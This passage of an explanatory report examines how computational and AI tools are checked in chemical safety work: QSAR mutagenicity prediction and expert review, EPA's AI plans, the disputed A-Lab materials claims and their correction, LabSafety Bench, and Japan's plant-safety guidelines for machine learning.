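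A second round, from 2020 to 2022, involved 21 teams, 1,589 new chemicals and some deep-learning models. Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, in *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity*, found no overall improvement on the first round. Teams that had taken part in both rounds detected more mutagens than newcomers did. They thought the main limit was that the training data and expert rules covered too few kinds of chemical and too few ways of damaging DNA, which a better algorithm cannot make up for.

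Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, reanalysed 109 models from both rounds. Teams could choose which chemicals to predict, and models that predicted fewer tended to score better. After adjusting for this, Uesawa estimated that the best model, which came from his own university, would reach a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76.9 per cent on all chemicals. The assumed figures of 70 and 85 per cent average 77.5, so they roughly match the best model in the competition.

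Honma writes that the average accuracy of many tools has risen to about 85 per cent. As with rare plant upsets, accuracy alone means little here, because a program that labelled every chemical in the first challenge harmless would have scored 85.5 per cent.

Models perform better on familiar kinds of chemical. *Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* reports that two commercial programs each detected 31 of the 44 mutagens (70.5 per cent) in a set of 406 food flavourings. A company should therefore ask how a model performs on its own type of chemistry, since the same program can be adequate for flavourings and nearly useless for aromatic amines.

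### What the expert adds

*In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential* (Dobo, Greene and colleagues, 2012) surveyed drug companies two years before M7 took effect. Negative results from software alone were right 94 per cent of the time, and expert interpretation raised this to 99 per cent. A second model made no significant difference once an expert had interpreted the output. If these figures are typical, experts found about five of every six mutagens the software had missed.

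A 2013 paper, *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, compared two such surveys in the United States and Europe. Negative results from the primary program, usually a rule-based one, were right at least 78 per cent of the time in every company. The share often rose above 90 per cent after an expert review, a second model or both. Because some companies added both, the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. Companies also reported on their own experts, who may have known of unpublished tests on similar chemicals, an advantage that a regulator or a small manufacturer may not have.

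Later figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggest a smaller effect. Amberg and colleagues report that the agency's specialists reviewed predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017 and agreed with the software's combined result 87 per cent of the time. They changed 2.1 per cent of the negative results to positive and 4.2 per cent of the positive results to negative. They changed indeterminate results more often, 61 per cent to negative and 11 per cent to positive.

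The FDA figures show how often experts changed a result, but not how often they were right to. They can still be compared with the companies' data. If about 8 per cent of double negatives are mutagens and experts change only 2 per cent of double negatives to positives, they catch at most a quarter of the missed mutagens, far fewer than five in six. The comparison is rough, because the FDA combined three software packages and its impurities were different chemicals, but it is a reason not to assume that a review today brings the gain reported in 2012.

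It is harder to find out how often experts turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Companies seldom test an impurity that an expert has cleared, so a wrong clearance usually goes undetected. Amberg and colleagues note that past testing generally covered only class 3, the impurities with an unresolved alert.

The table shows where overruling the models is risky. An expert who dismissed every alert from the statistical model alone, on the grounds that the rule-based model found no known mechanism, would clear 353 chemicals, of which 87 are mutagens. Dismissing every alert from the rule-based model alone would clear 499 chemicals, of which 187 are mutagens. An expert improves on the models only by choosing well which alerts to dismiss, and the time and cost of a test give a company a motive to dismiss too many. Automation bias could lead an expert to the opposite mistake of accepting two negative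 predictions without looking for what both models missed.

Experts can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. One impurity in the case studies reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, which shows evidence of mutagenicity. Amberg and colleagues regard class 3 as the cautious choice, but they would accept class 5 with suitable justification, because the related sodium azide did not cause cancer in a two-year animal study. Reviewers could therefore disagree on whether to limit this impurity to 1.5 micrograms a day. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, which covers a 2016 meeting in Tokyo, noted that scientists had not agreed on how experts should judge predictions. Researchers have since proposed procedures, but M7 prescribes none.

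As a further check, FDA reviewers look at the company's software, results and reasoning, and can refer doubtful cases to a specialist group that may run the models again. In 2016 the group received 217 requests covering 473 chemicals, 90 per cent of them for generic drugs. Reasons for referral include poor documentation, unfamiliar software, a conclusion that conflicts with the models without explanation, and an outdated software version. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues point out in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that suppliers release new versions about once a year while a drug takes six or seven years to develop, so the prediction for an impurity may change in that time.

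The Japanese challenge would be a good model for testing reviewers. A regulator could give them several hundred structures with the software's output and withhold the Ames results. If 15 per cent of 400 chemicals are mutagens, the test includes 60, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of them from one who catches three-quarters. The results would also show how many correct alerts reviewers dismiss, which neither the surveys nor the FDA's figures reveal.

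### A checklist for each prediction

In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, set out five principles for judging (Q)SAR models, and M7 relies on them. A model needs a defined endpoint (here, the result of a standard Ames test), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation.

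These principles apply to a model as a whole, and a good model can still be wrong about a particular chemical. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* therefore adds guidance on individual predictions, aimed mainly at regulators. It applies to any modelling technique and any kind of toxicity. The training slides for the framework, published by the American Society for Cellular and Computational Toxicology (ASCCT), list four questions, which fit the aromatic amines well:

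- Is the input correct? The structure must be the right one, including its arrangement in space. Furuhama and colleagues kept stereoisomers, molecules with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space, as separate chemicals because their Ames results sometimes differ.
- Is the substance within the applicability domain? For Derek Nexus and the amines, the answer was yes.
- Is the prediction reliable? Here it was not, and a reviewer could learn this only by looking at how the program performed on similar amines.
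- Is the outcome fit for purpose? A weak negative may be good enough for choosing which of 50 candidates to test first, and unacceptable for deciding that nobody needs to test an impurity.

When a conclusion combines several predictions, as under M7, the reviewer assesses each one and then the combination. The second edition of the framework adds a reporting format for this. The reviewer still needs specialist knowledge and time to make these assessments.

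### A regulator short of reviewers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is short of that time. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the agency before making a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to review the notice, or up to 180 with an extension. On 1 June 2026 it had 571 new-chemical submissions pending, according to law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), down from 584 in January. At that rate of decline, clearing the backlog would take about 18 years.

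Reviews of chemicals already on the market are late too. A court-approved agreement required the EPA to finish 11 risk evaluations in 2026, and by late June it had finished one. The EPA's authority to collect fees from manufacturers was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and congressional committees were considering cuts to the agency's budget. Losing the fees or part of the budget would leave fewer people to review chemicals.

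EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin told Congress in May 2025 that new technology, including AI, would help clear the backlog. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) reports that the agency had 17 AI projects on its internal list in late 2024 and 103 by August 2025. In *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026), lawyers at Greenberg Traurig examined the official inventory, updated in April 2026, and concluded that practical adoption was "much more aspirational than real". Many of the tools in use did routine work such as scheduling or comparing documents.

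| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Ranking scientific papers for reviews of air-quality standards | In use, April 2026 |
| Choosing which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect | In use, April 2026 |
| Summarising public comments and drafting replies in one region | Pilot, April 2026 |
| Extracting data from pesticide registration documents | Not yet deployed, April 2026 |
| "AI Chemist Assistant", to find data on a chemical and its close relatives | Planned, August 2025 |
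| "EcoVault", to summarise scientific studies for chemical safety staff | Planned, August 2025 |

The last two tools would affect chemical reviews most directly, though neither would decide whether a chemical is safe. The AI Chemist Assistant would do the searching that an expert does when comparing an untested chemical with similar chemicals that have been tested, and the agency thought it might save hundreds of staff hours per review. If it saved 200 hours on each of the 571 pending submissions, the total would be about 114,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 60 people.

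EPA policy forbids staff to rely on AI-generated answers without thorough verification, so some of the time saved would go into checking. If verification took 50 hours per review, the saving would fall to about a year's work for 45 people, which is still substantial. But verification would seldom reveal a mutagenic relative that the search had missed. Reviewing a language model's HAZOP draft has the same weakness. The agency could test whether the tool misses relatives by running it on chemicals whose relatives its staff have already found by hand.

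The agency says AI will make reviews "more efficient and robust". Its chief AI officer, Niki Maslin, adds that a tool is only as good as its data. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, welcomes the tools because they could shorten reviews and make them more consistent. It also wants human oversight, protection for trade secrets and enough openness for outsiders to reproduce the results.

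The last two of these conditions can conflict, because companies own much of the toxicity data and outsiders cannot see it. The Japanese challenge partly solved this problem. Suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and trained their models on the data, and the models' performance was published while most of the chemicals stayed secret.

Critics doubt the administration's motives as well as the technology. Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society expects the administration to use AI to reduce environmental protections. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University who has long promoted AI in the field, thinks the methods exist or are emerging, but that specialists should use them while trust is still being built. That advice is hard for the agency to follow, because it wants the tools to make up for a shortage of specialists' time.

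In June 2026 a dispute broke out over the EPA's method for faster reviews of existing chemicals, rather than over an AI tool. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group, released an internal training video made for about 80 staff, in which senior science adviser Anna Lowit told them to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and added, "when it passes, stop". *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports that advocates fear this approach could skip necessary precautions. The EPA was also under pressure to work faster, since it had finished none of more than two dozen reviews by the legal deadline.

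A reviewer can reasonably stop at the first pass if that calculation assumes the highest plausible exposure and the most sensitive people, because a more detailed calculation would only confirm the result. It is dangerous, however, to respond to a fail by trying other methods, no more reliable than the first, until one gives a pass. In the earlier example of 2,000 chemicals, M7's rule, which requires both models to be negative, cleared 27 mutagens. A reviewer who used the same two independent models but stopped at the first negative result would clear 153.

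## The A-Lab: a robot laboratory's claims and the chemists' re-analysis

In toxicity prediction, a laboratory test can overrule the model, but at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software also interpreted the test results. The A-Lab makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the same data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

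### From a predicted compound to a powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same elements in the same proportions has a lower calculated energy. According to the corrected version of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the team looked for stable or nearly stable compounds that the database listed as never made, and removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of published syntheses. Of the 432 that remained, 146 should survive in air, and the team chose its targets from those.

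A model trained on 33,343 published recipes then found the known compounds most similar to each target and chose ingredients based on their recipes. To make the phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄, for example, it took the recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model chose the furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm proposed a new recipe based on the reactions observed so far.

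### How a diffraction pattern identifies a compound

The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, n is a whole number and θ is half the angle through which the beam turns. A powder therefore gives a series of peaks whose positions depend on the distances between layers and whose heights depend on which atoms the layers contain.

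One A-Lab target was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, whose atoms repeat every 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays of 1.541 ångströms, sin θ is 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, which puts the first peak at 2θ = 21.1°. Another layer of atoms lies halfway between each pair of repeating layers, and at this angle its reflection is exactly out of step with theirs. In the predicted crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium, so the reflections differ in strength and cancel only partly, leaving a small peak. If nickel and magnesium share the sites at random, every layer is the same on average and the peak disappears.

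Chemists call this random sharing compositional disorder. It can be very hard to detect when the elements have similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays scatter from electrons. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the amplitude of the leftover reflection is proportional to the difference, 16, and the height of its peak to 16 squared. Chromium and iron have 24 and 26, so the equivalent peak is roughly 64 times weaker. For tin and antimony, with 50 and 51, it is about 256 times weaker and would usually be lost in the noise.

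The Materials Project contains only ordered crystals, because its calculations need a whole atom on each site. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as an ordered compound that nobody has made. If a laboratory makes the disordered form, the measured diffraction pattern may be almost identical to the one calculated for the "new" compound.

### One program checking another

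A neural network made the first identification. The team trained it on simulated patterns of the target and known compounds of the same elements. The network ran 100 times on each sample with some of its connections randomly switched off, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence.

A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which calculates a whole pattern from assumed crystal structures and adjusts quantities such as the lattice size and the proportions of each compound until it matches the measurement. The usual measure of misfit is

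R = √[Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w·observed²]

where w gives less weight to points with more random noise. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the program learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing R. Its training data were eight patterns of a single compound, lithium manganese oxide, and the team tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Almost everything the A-Lab made was outside the applicability domain that such training supports.

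A low R is also weak evidence that a compound is ordered. Suppose a scan has 9,000 points averaging 500 counts, w is 1/observed, and the model misfits the pattern by 8.00 per cent. If an error in the model's predicted peaks adds a difference of 100 counts at 20 of those points, R rises only to 8.06 per cent, although a chemist looking at the plot would see the discrepancy at once. Leeman and colleagues stress that the presence or absence of one small peak can decide whether a compound is ordered, and that no value of R is enough to show that a model is even approximately right.

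The second program was supposed to confirm the first, but both used the same pattern, and the second started its refinement from the compounds the network had named. If the network chose the ordered target over a known disordered relative, a good fit would seem to confirm the mistake. Staff analysed poor fits by hand, but where they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted a success. No specialist checked before publication whether known compounds could explain each pattern equally well.

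At two hours for each of the 41 claimed successes, this work would have taken one person only about two weeks.

### What the re-analysis found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the article on social media soon after it appeared, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). They and their colleagues examined 43 samples, the A-Lab's 41 and two that its staff had made by reheating failed products. They reconstructed the measurements from the published plots and refitted many of them with the same refinement software.

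The A-Lab had classed seven of the 43 as partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the product. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error, and some samples had several.

| Error | Samples, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to prove anything | 18 | KBaPrWO₆, with clear peaks unexplained |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered and fitted as disordered |
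| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 | Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, described as disordered in 1970 |
| The compound is right but already reported | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Only one sample, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of these problems in its analysis, and other chemists had already reported that compound too. Leeman and colleagues accepted that three of the 58 targets (5 per cent) had been made, but they did not accept any as a discovery.

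The Mg₃NiO₄ sample lacked the peak at 21.1°. Its lattice spacing of 4.203 ångströms is about 26 per cent of the way from that of magnesium oxide (4.214) to that of nickel oxide (4.172). The recipe contained 25 per cent nickel, so the ingredients had combined in the right proportions, but into one of a series of mixed oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

Other samples were probably mixtures. The pattern of the supposed K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ fits a mixture of a known potassium titanium phosphate and chromium oxide, which suggests that much of the chromium never entered the phosphate. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would show whether the atoms are ordered lies at 9.3°, below the 10° at which the A-Lab's scans started. Five of the targets were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

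The reconstructed data were worse than the originals, and for many of the phosphates Leeman and colleagues only matched peaks to known compounds, without a full refinement. They do not call their fits definitive. Their case rests on the burden of proof, since a pattern that known compounds explain does not require a new one. This shows that the article had not demonstrated a new material, but it does not establish what each sample contained.

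### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with further data. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples" but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that the new evidence showed that the products contained the right ingredients. This does not settle whether the lab made the intended compounds, because a mixture of potassium titanium phosphate and chromium oxide also contains all the elements of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃.

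*Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, states that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the result. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel" in the paper's title to "inorganic".

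| Account | What counts as success | Targets made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article, 2023 | The software finds the target in the product, even if it is less than half | 41 of 58 | Claimed |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | The evidence favours the predicted compound over known ones | 3 of 58 | None |
| Corrected article, 2026 | The product is an ordered or partly disordered version of the target | 36 of 57 | No longer claimed |

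The argument over novelty is therefore settled in the critics' favor. The corrected article notes earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The remaining gap between 3 and 36 is partly a matter of definition, because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target and Leeman and colleagues do not. The two groups also disagree about the evidence. The manual re-analysis compared each target with known alternatives and found satisfactory fits only when the target was included, whereas Leeman and colleagues had fitted some of the same patterns without it.

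The corrected count is the useful one for a company that wants a powder of a given composition. If the company needs the predicted properties, atomic order also matters, because it can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnet. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

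### How often the predictions come true

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida tested the same kind of prediction by hand. They melted together the ingredients of 34 metallic compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported, one of them at a composition known since 1974. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones.

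A separate model, which estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone, gave more than 50 per cent for nine of those ten and 20 per cent or less for the four new structures. Running such a model before choosing targets takes very little computation, and it could have identified many of the A-Lab's own targets as likely to be disordered.

The Florida team also had trouble establishing which compounds were new. It had screened out known ones mainly through the databases, one of which labelled YSnCu as theoretical although another contained it. The team found the papers describing three of its products only in a later, more thorough search. Specialists can also mistake known compounds for new ones, but this team corrected the error before publishing.

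Success rates vary widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. They suggest that the first group may have succeeded because chemists already have good intuition about which members of that family are stable.

### Software that offers several answers

The Berkeley group has since changed how it identifies its products. Its newer program, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), tests combinations of known compounds, adding one compound at a time until another no longer improves the fit enough. If several combinations fit, it returns all of them in ranked order. It also groups compounds with nearly identical patterns and reports the whole group.

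This is a more useful form of uncertainty than a score such as "90 per cent" from the older network, because it gives a chemist something to check. If the target appears next to a known mixture, the chemist can choose a measurement that separates them. Dara does not determine which atoms sit on which sites, so experts must still judge whether a structure is disordered. It can identify only the structures in its reference set. The disordered form of one A-Lab target, MgCuP₂O₇, had been in the literature since 1990 but was missing from the main crystal database.

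The A-Lab's routine now includes expert review. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the A-Lab heated 1,035 pairs of ingredients. Dara analysed the patterns first, then human experts checked every identification and refined the pattern themselves where they disagreed. The analysis left out 35 samples, mostly because the robots could not recover them as powder. The two ingredients had reacted with each other in only a quarter of the remaining 1,000.

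The checking matters here because the results became training data, and each misidentified product would have added a false example. The group combined the results with published syntheses to build a model that predicts the temperature at which two powders start to react. Its average error was 88°C, compared with 131°C for the traditional rule of thumb.

If an expert spends ten minutes on each diffraction pattern, reviewing 1,000 patterns takes about 170 hours, or a month of one person's work. Leeman and colleagues warned that a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis. Having the model give several ranked answers should shorten the review, since the expert can spend most of the time on patterns where the top answers are close. Recording how often experts overrule the first-ranked answer would show which kinds of pattern they can safely approve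 quickly.

### From the crucible to the plant

The A-Lab's misidentifications harmed nobody, but they took up other chemists' time and led to a correction more than two years later. Outsiders could find the errors because the team had published its diffraction patterns, which a company developing a product would seldom do. A company has other protection, because it scales up in stages, much as ENEOS Materials did with its controller, and tests the process at each stage.

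Reaction calorimetry, for example, measures the heat a mixture gives off as it reacts. If a liquid mixture releases 200 kilojoules per kilogram and needs 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by 1°C, it will heat up by 100°C if the cooling fails. The danger grows with the size of the vessel. A 10-cubic-metre reactor holds 10,000 times as much as a one-litre flask of the same shape but has only about 460 times the surface. Each litre therefore has about one-twentieth of the cooling area, so a reaction that stays cool in the flask can run away in the reactor.

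Calorimetry and pilot runs test the real mixture, so a wrong name on the sample does not affect their results. Hazard reviews are more vulnerable to a wrong name, because the team looks up what is known about the named substance, and a toxicity model works only from the structure it receives. A team reviewing "K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃" might never consider loose chromium oxide dust.

A correctly identified product can also come with a recipe that nobody has examined for hazards. The A-Lab's successful recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉ used diammonium phosphate, which gives off toxic ammonia when heated. Making each formula unit of the product releases four molecules of ammonia, so a 5-gram sample would release about 1 gram and a one-tonne batch about 190 kilograms. The algorithms rank recipes by their similarity to published ones and by the energy available to drive the reaction. Neither measure accounts for the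 ammonia, so a HAZOP of the furnace and its exhaust would have to identify the hazard.

### Testing language models on laboratory hazards

Some laboratories may turn to a language model for this kind of warning. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests how good the warnings are. It has 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. For each scenario, the model has to identify the hidden dangers in one task and respond to a complex, high-stakes situation in another.

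The researchers tested 19 models and found that none was flawless and that the models adapted poorly to complex scenarios. They advise laboratories to choose a high-scoring model and use it only under human oversight. Extra training on safety material substantially improved the smaller models, but more elaborate strategies helped surprisingly little. Today's models are much stronger and probably score better, but the difference between the two parts of the test still matters.

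A multiple-choice question names the hazard, so the model only has to recognise it. In the scenarios the model has to think of the hazard itself, which is closer to what a HAZOP team does and is where language models' omissions are hardest to see. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. If each question has four options, a model that knows 80 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 85 per cent. Even a model that is right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 36 per cent chance of answering 20 independent questions without a mistake.

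A laboratory can adapt the scenario test to work it already understands. It could give the model the CaFe₂P₂O₉ recipe scaled up to a tonne, ask for a review of the plan with no mention of gases in the prompt, and check whether ammonia appears in the answer.

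## Japan's plant safety guidelines for machine learning

The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) set out an official Japanese method for deciding how much checking a machine-learning model in a chemical plant needs. The company grades the model by the harm a wrong output could do and by how far people could catch the mistake. The guidelines come from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which brings together the economy and health ministries and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA).

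The council was worried about ageing plants and a shortage of safety staff, and it thought machine learning could help with both. Companies were running trials but hesitated to go further because there was no accepted way to show that a model was reliable. One plant owner told the council that it could leave only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need inspecting at all. A vendor said it struggled to convince customers.

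The first edition came out in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition added answers to common questions, seven practical examples and an explanation of how the method relates to HAZOPs. There appears to be no third edition.

The guidelines are voluntary. FDMA sent the second edition to local fire authorities with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), issued as advice. They still carry some legal weight, because a notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act has made clear since 2020 that companies may use AI in statutory inspections, and it requires them to take safety into account by consulting material such as these guidelines.

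### Three levels of quality and five uses

The council based the structure of its guidelines on a general machine learning guideline from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a government research body. The structure has three levels of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who use it. External quality is what the model must do to make that possible. Internal quality covers how developers build and maintain the model, including its data.

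Operators need correct warnings early enough to act, so a warning model must miss as few signs of abnormality as possible. Developers therefore need training data that thoroughly cover normal operation, because the model treats anything outside that range as abnormal. Operators also need few false alarms. The council classifies missed signs under "risk avoidance" and false alarms under "performance", and companies grade the two separately.

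The guidelines work through five uses:

- predicting the wall thickness of pipes
- screening photographs of pipes for corrosion
- judging how far equipment has deteriorated
- detecting early signs of abnormality
- recommending operating conditions

A company can apply the same method to other uses. The method covers only errors by the model, so hardware faults, cyber security, screen design and staff procedures need separate assessment.

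### How the grading works

The risk grade is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Grade 1 corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, and the other three grades subdivide the "no SIL" category in safety standards. Conventional software in that category gets ordinary quality control. Machine learning has no established equivalent, so the council wanted finer grades.

Most companies would start with this table. The three right-hand columns describe what stands between the model's output and the plant.

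| Worst harm from a wrong output | Model acts directly | Person confirms the model's decision | Model only supplements a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs medical attention, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 |
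| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scratches that the people at risk could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct damage includes repair, clean-up and emergency response but not lost production, which companies may add. The company uses whichever measure gives the most severe row, so a leak that hurts nobody but costs 10 million yen to clean up counts the same as an injury.

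The table leaves out how often an error might happen and treats every harm as likely, which is cautious and keeps the table simple. The top row always calls for a full assessment and the bottom row always gives 0, so the person's role affects the result only in the three middle rows.

In a full SIL assessment, the company considers all the safeguards together and determines how reliable each must be. If the model would need SIL 2 or higher, the company must redesign the system so that something other than the model provides that reliability. The council based this ban on the state of international discussion in March 2021. If the model would need SIL 1, it gets grade 1 and must also conform to IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard. Grade 1 alone does not qualify a model for SIL 1. If the model needs no SIL, the company returns to the table and uses grade 0.2 wherever the table calls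 for a full assessment.

For equipment covered by the functional safety standards, a company normally skips the table and goes straight to the full assessment. It can still start with the table if a HAZOP or similar study has already confirmed that the plant is safe, or if independent systems keep the plant safe whatever the model does.

### Grading a pipe-thickness model

Corrosion thins pipes from the inside, out of sight. Japanese law requires plants to measure the wall thickness of high-pressure gas pipes once a year, and many owners measure more often. Corrosion can still speed up between measurements, and owners who fear this replace sound pipes early. A model can estimate the current thickness from the flow, pressure, pipe material and contents. Yokogawa built one for the piping at the top of a crude oil column, using periodic measurements at 20 places over two years.

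If the model overestimates a pipe's thickness, engineers may leave a dangerous pipe in service, whereas an underestimate leads to an unnecessary measurement. Suppose a pipe must be at least 5.0 mm thick and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. If engineers measure every pipe with an estimate below 5.0 mm, they will miss a pipe that is exactly at the limit half the time. If they measure every pipe with an estimate below 5.6 mm, they will miss it 2 per cent of the time, but they will also measure 9 per cent of the pipes that are a safe 6.0 mm. Raising the threshold to 5.9 mm means they will miss the pipe at the limit 0.1 per cent of the time and measure 37 per cent of the 6.0 mm pipes.

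If a leak could injure a worker, the model falls in the second row of the table. It needs a full assessment if it cancels or orders measurements itself, or if it makes the decision and an engineer confirms it. If it only displays an estimated thickness and the engineer decides, the grade is 0.2. If the leak could kill someone, the model needs a full assessment in all three arrangements.

An external safety mechanism lowers a grade of 0.2 to 0.1. The mechanism is conventional software or hardware that monitors the model's output and limits or replaces any output that breaks a fixed rule. The company must develop it under functional safety standards and keep it running continuously. In one of the seven cases in the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), the engineering firm JGC names its existing corrosion calculation as the mechanism.

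For example, engineers might have measured a pipe wall at 6.0 mm a year ago, and the conventional calculation assumes that it loses 0.5 mm a year. If the model estimates 5.9 mm, such a mechanism could replace this with 5.5 mm. That catches ordinary overestimates. But if the wall has actually lost 1.5 mm, the engineer will see 5.5 mm when it is 4.5 mm thick. The mechanism gives no protection when the model misses sudden corrosion, and detecting sudden corrosion is the main safety reason for having the model.

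An interlock acts on the plant independently of the model. For example, a gas detector might close the isolation valves when it senses a leak, regardless of the thickness the model estimated. Because an interlock can reduce the harm, it affects which row of the table applies. If the company can show that its independent systems prevent any injury or significant damage, the grade is 0.

The council gives no credit for a second learned model because it considers redundancy between such models hard to establish at present. It counts a group of voting models as one model.

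### The Yokkaichi column as a published example

Yokogawa and JSR, the former owner of the Yokkaichi plant, supplied another of the seven cases. The case evidently describes the distillation column controller about a year before the plant connected it to the valves.

| What the plant needs | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Conditions stay within the equipment's safe operating limits | Keep its output within a matching range |
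| Stable output in varying conditions | Predict operating values with a set level of accuracy |
| Better energy efficiency than before | Recommend values that keep the efficiency indicators above a set level |

The first two rows concern risk avoidance, and the last concerns performance. The developers tested the model on a year of data from the real plant. At that stage the operator judged each recommendation before using it, so the right-hand column of the grading table applied. The summary does not include the final grade for this or any other case.

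If a wrong valve setting could injure someone, an advisory model would get a grade of 0.2, or 0.1 if an external safety mechanism enforces the range. Once the plant connected the model to the valves, the first column, for direct control, applied, and the same injury would call for a full assessment. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown may have been good enough to justify the bottom row, where the grade is the same with or without direct control. Either way, the company would have to grade the model again. The council advises companies that plan to automate later to consider the future grade from the start.

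The refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks describe a model that controls a plant directly. For safety, they require the model to show when conditions are outside the range it was trained on, and they limit how often it may wrongly report that conditions are within that range. The level transmitter at Texas City gave no such signal when the liquid rose above its range. More companies should copy this requirement.

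### What evidence the grade asks for

The safety grade and a separate performance level determine how much evidence the developers must produce. Safety grade 0.1 requires level 1 evidence, 0.2 requires level 2, and 1 requires level 3. If the performance level requires a higher level of evidence, the higher level applies.

At every level, the evidence covers the same eight topics, which span requirements analysis, training data, the model's accuracy and stability, software, and upkeep. At level 1, developers record the main factors that could degrade the model, such as the season, a change of product or a start-up, and design the data to include them. At level 2, they analyse the risks to the whole system and cover the most important factors in pairs. At level 3, they must also use an engineering method such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures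 that could cause it.

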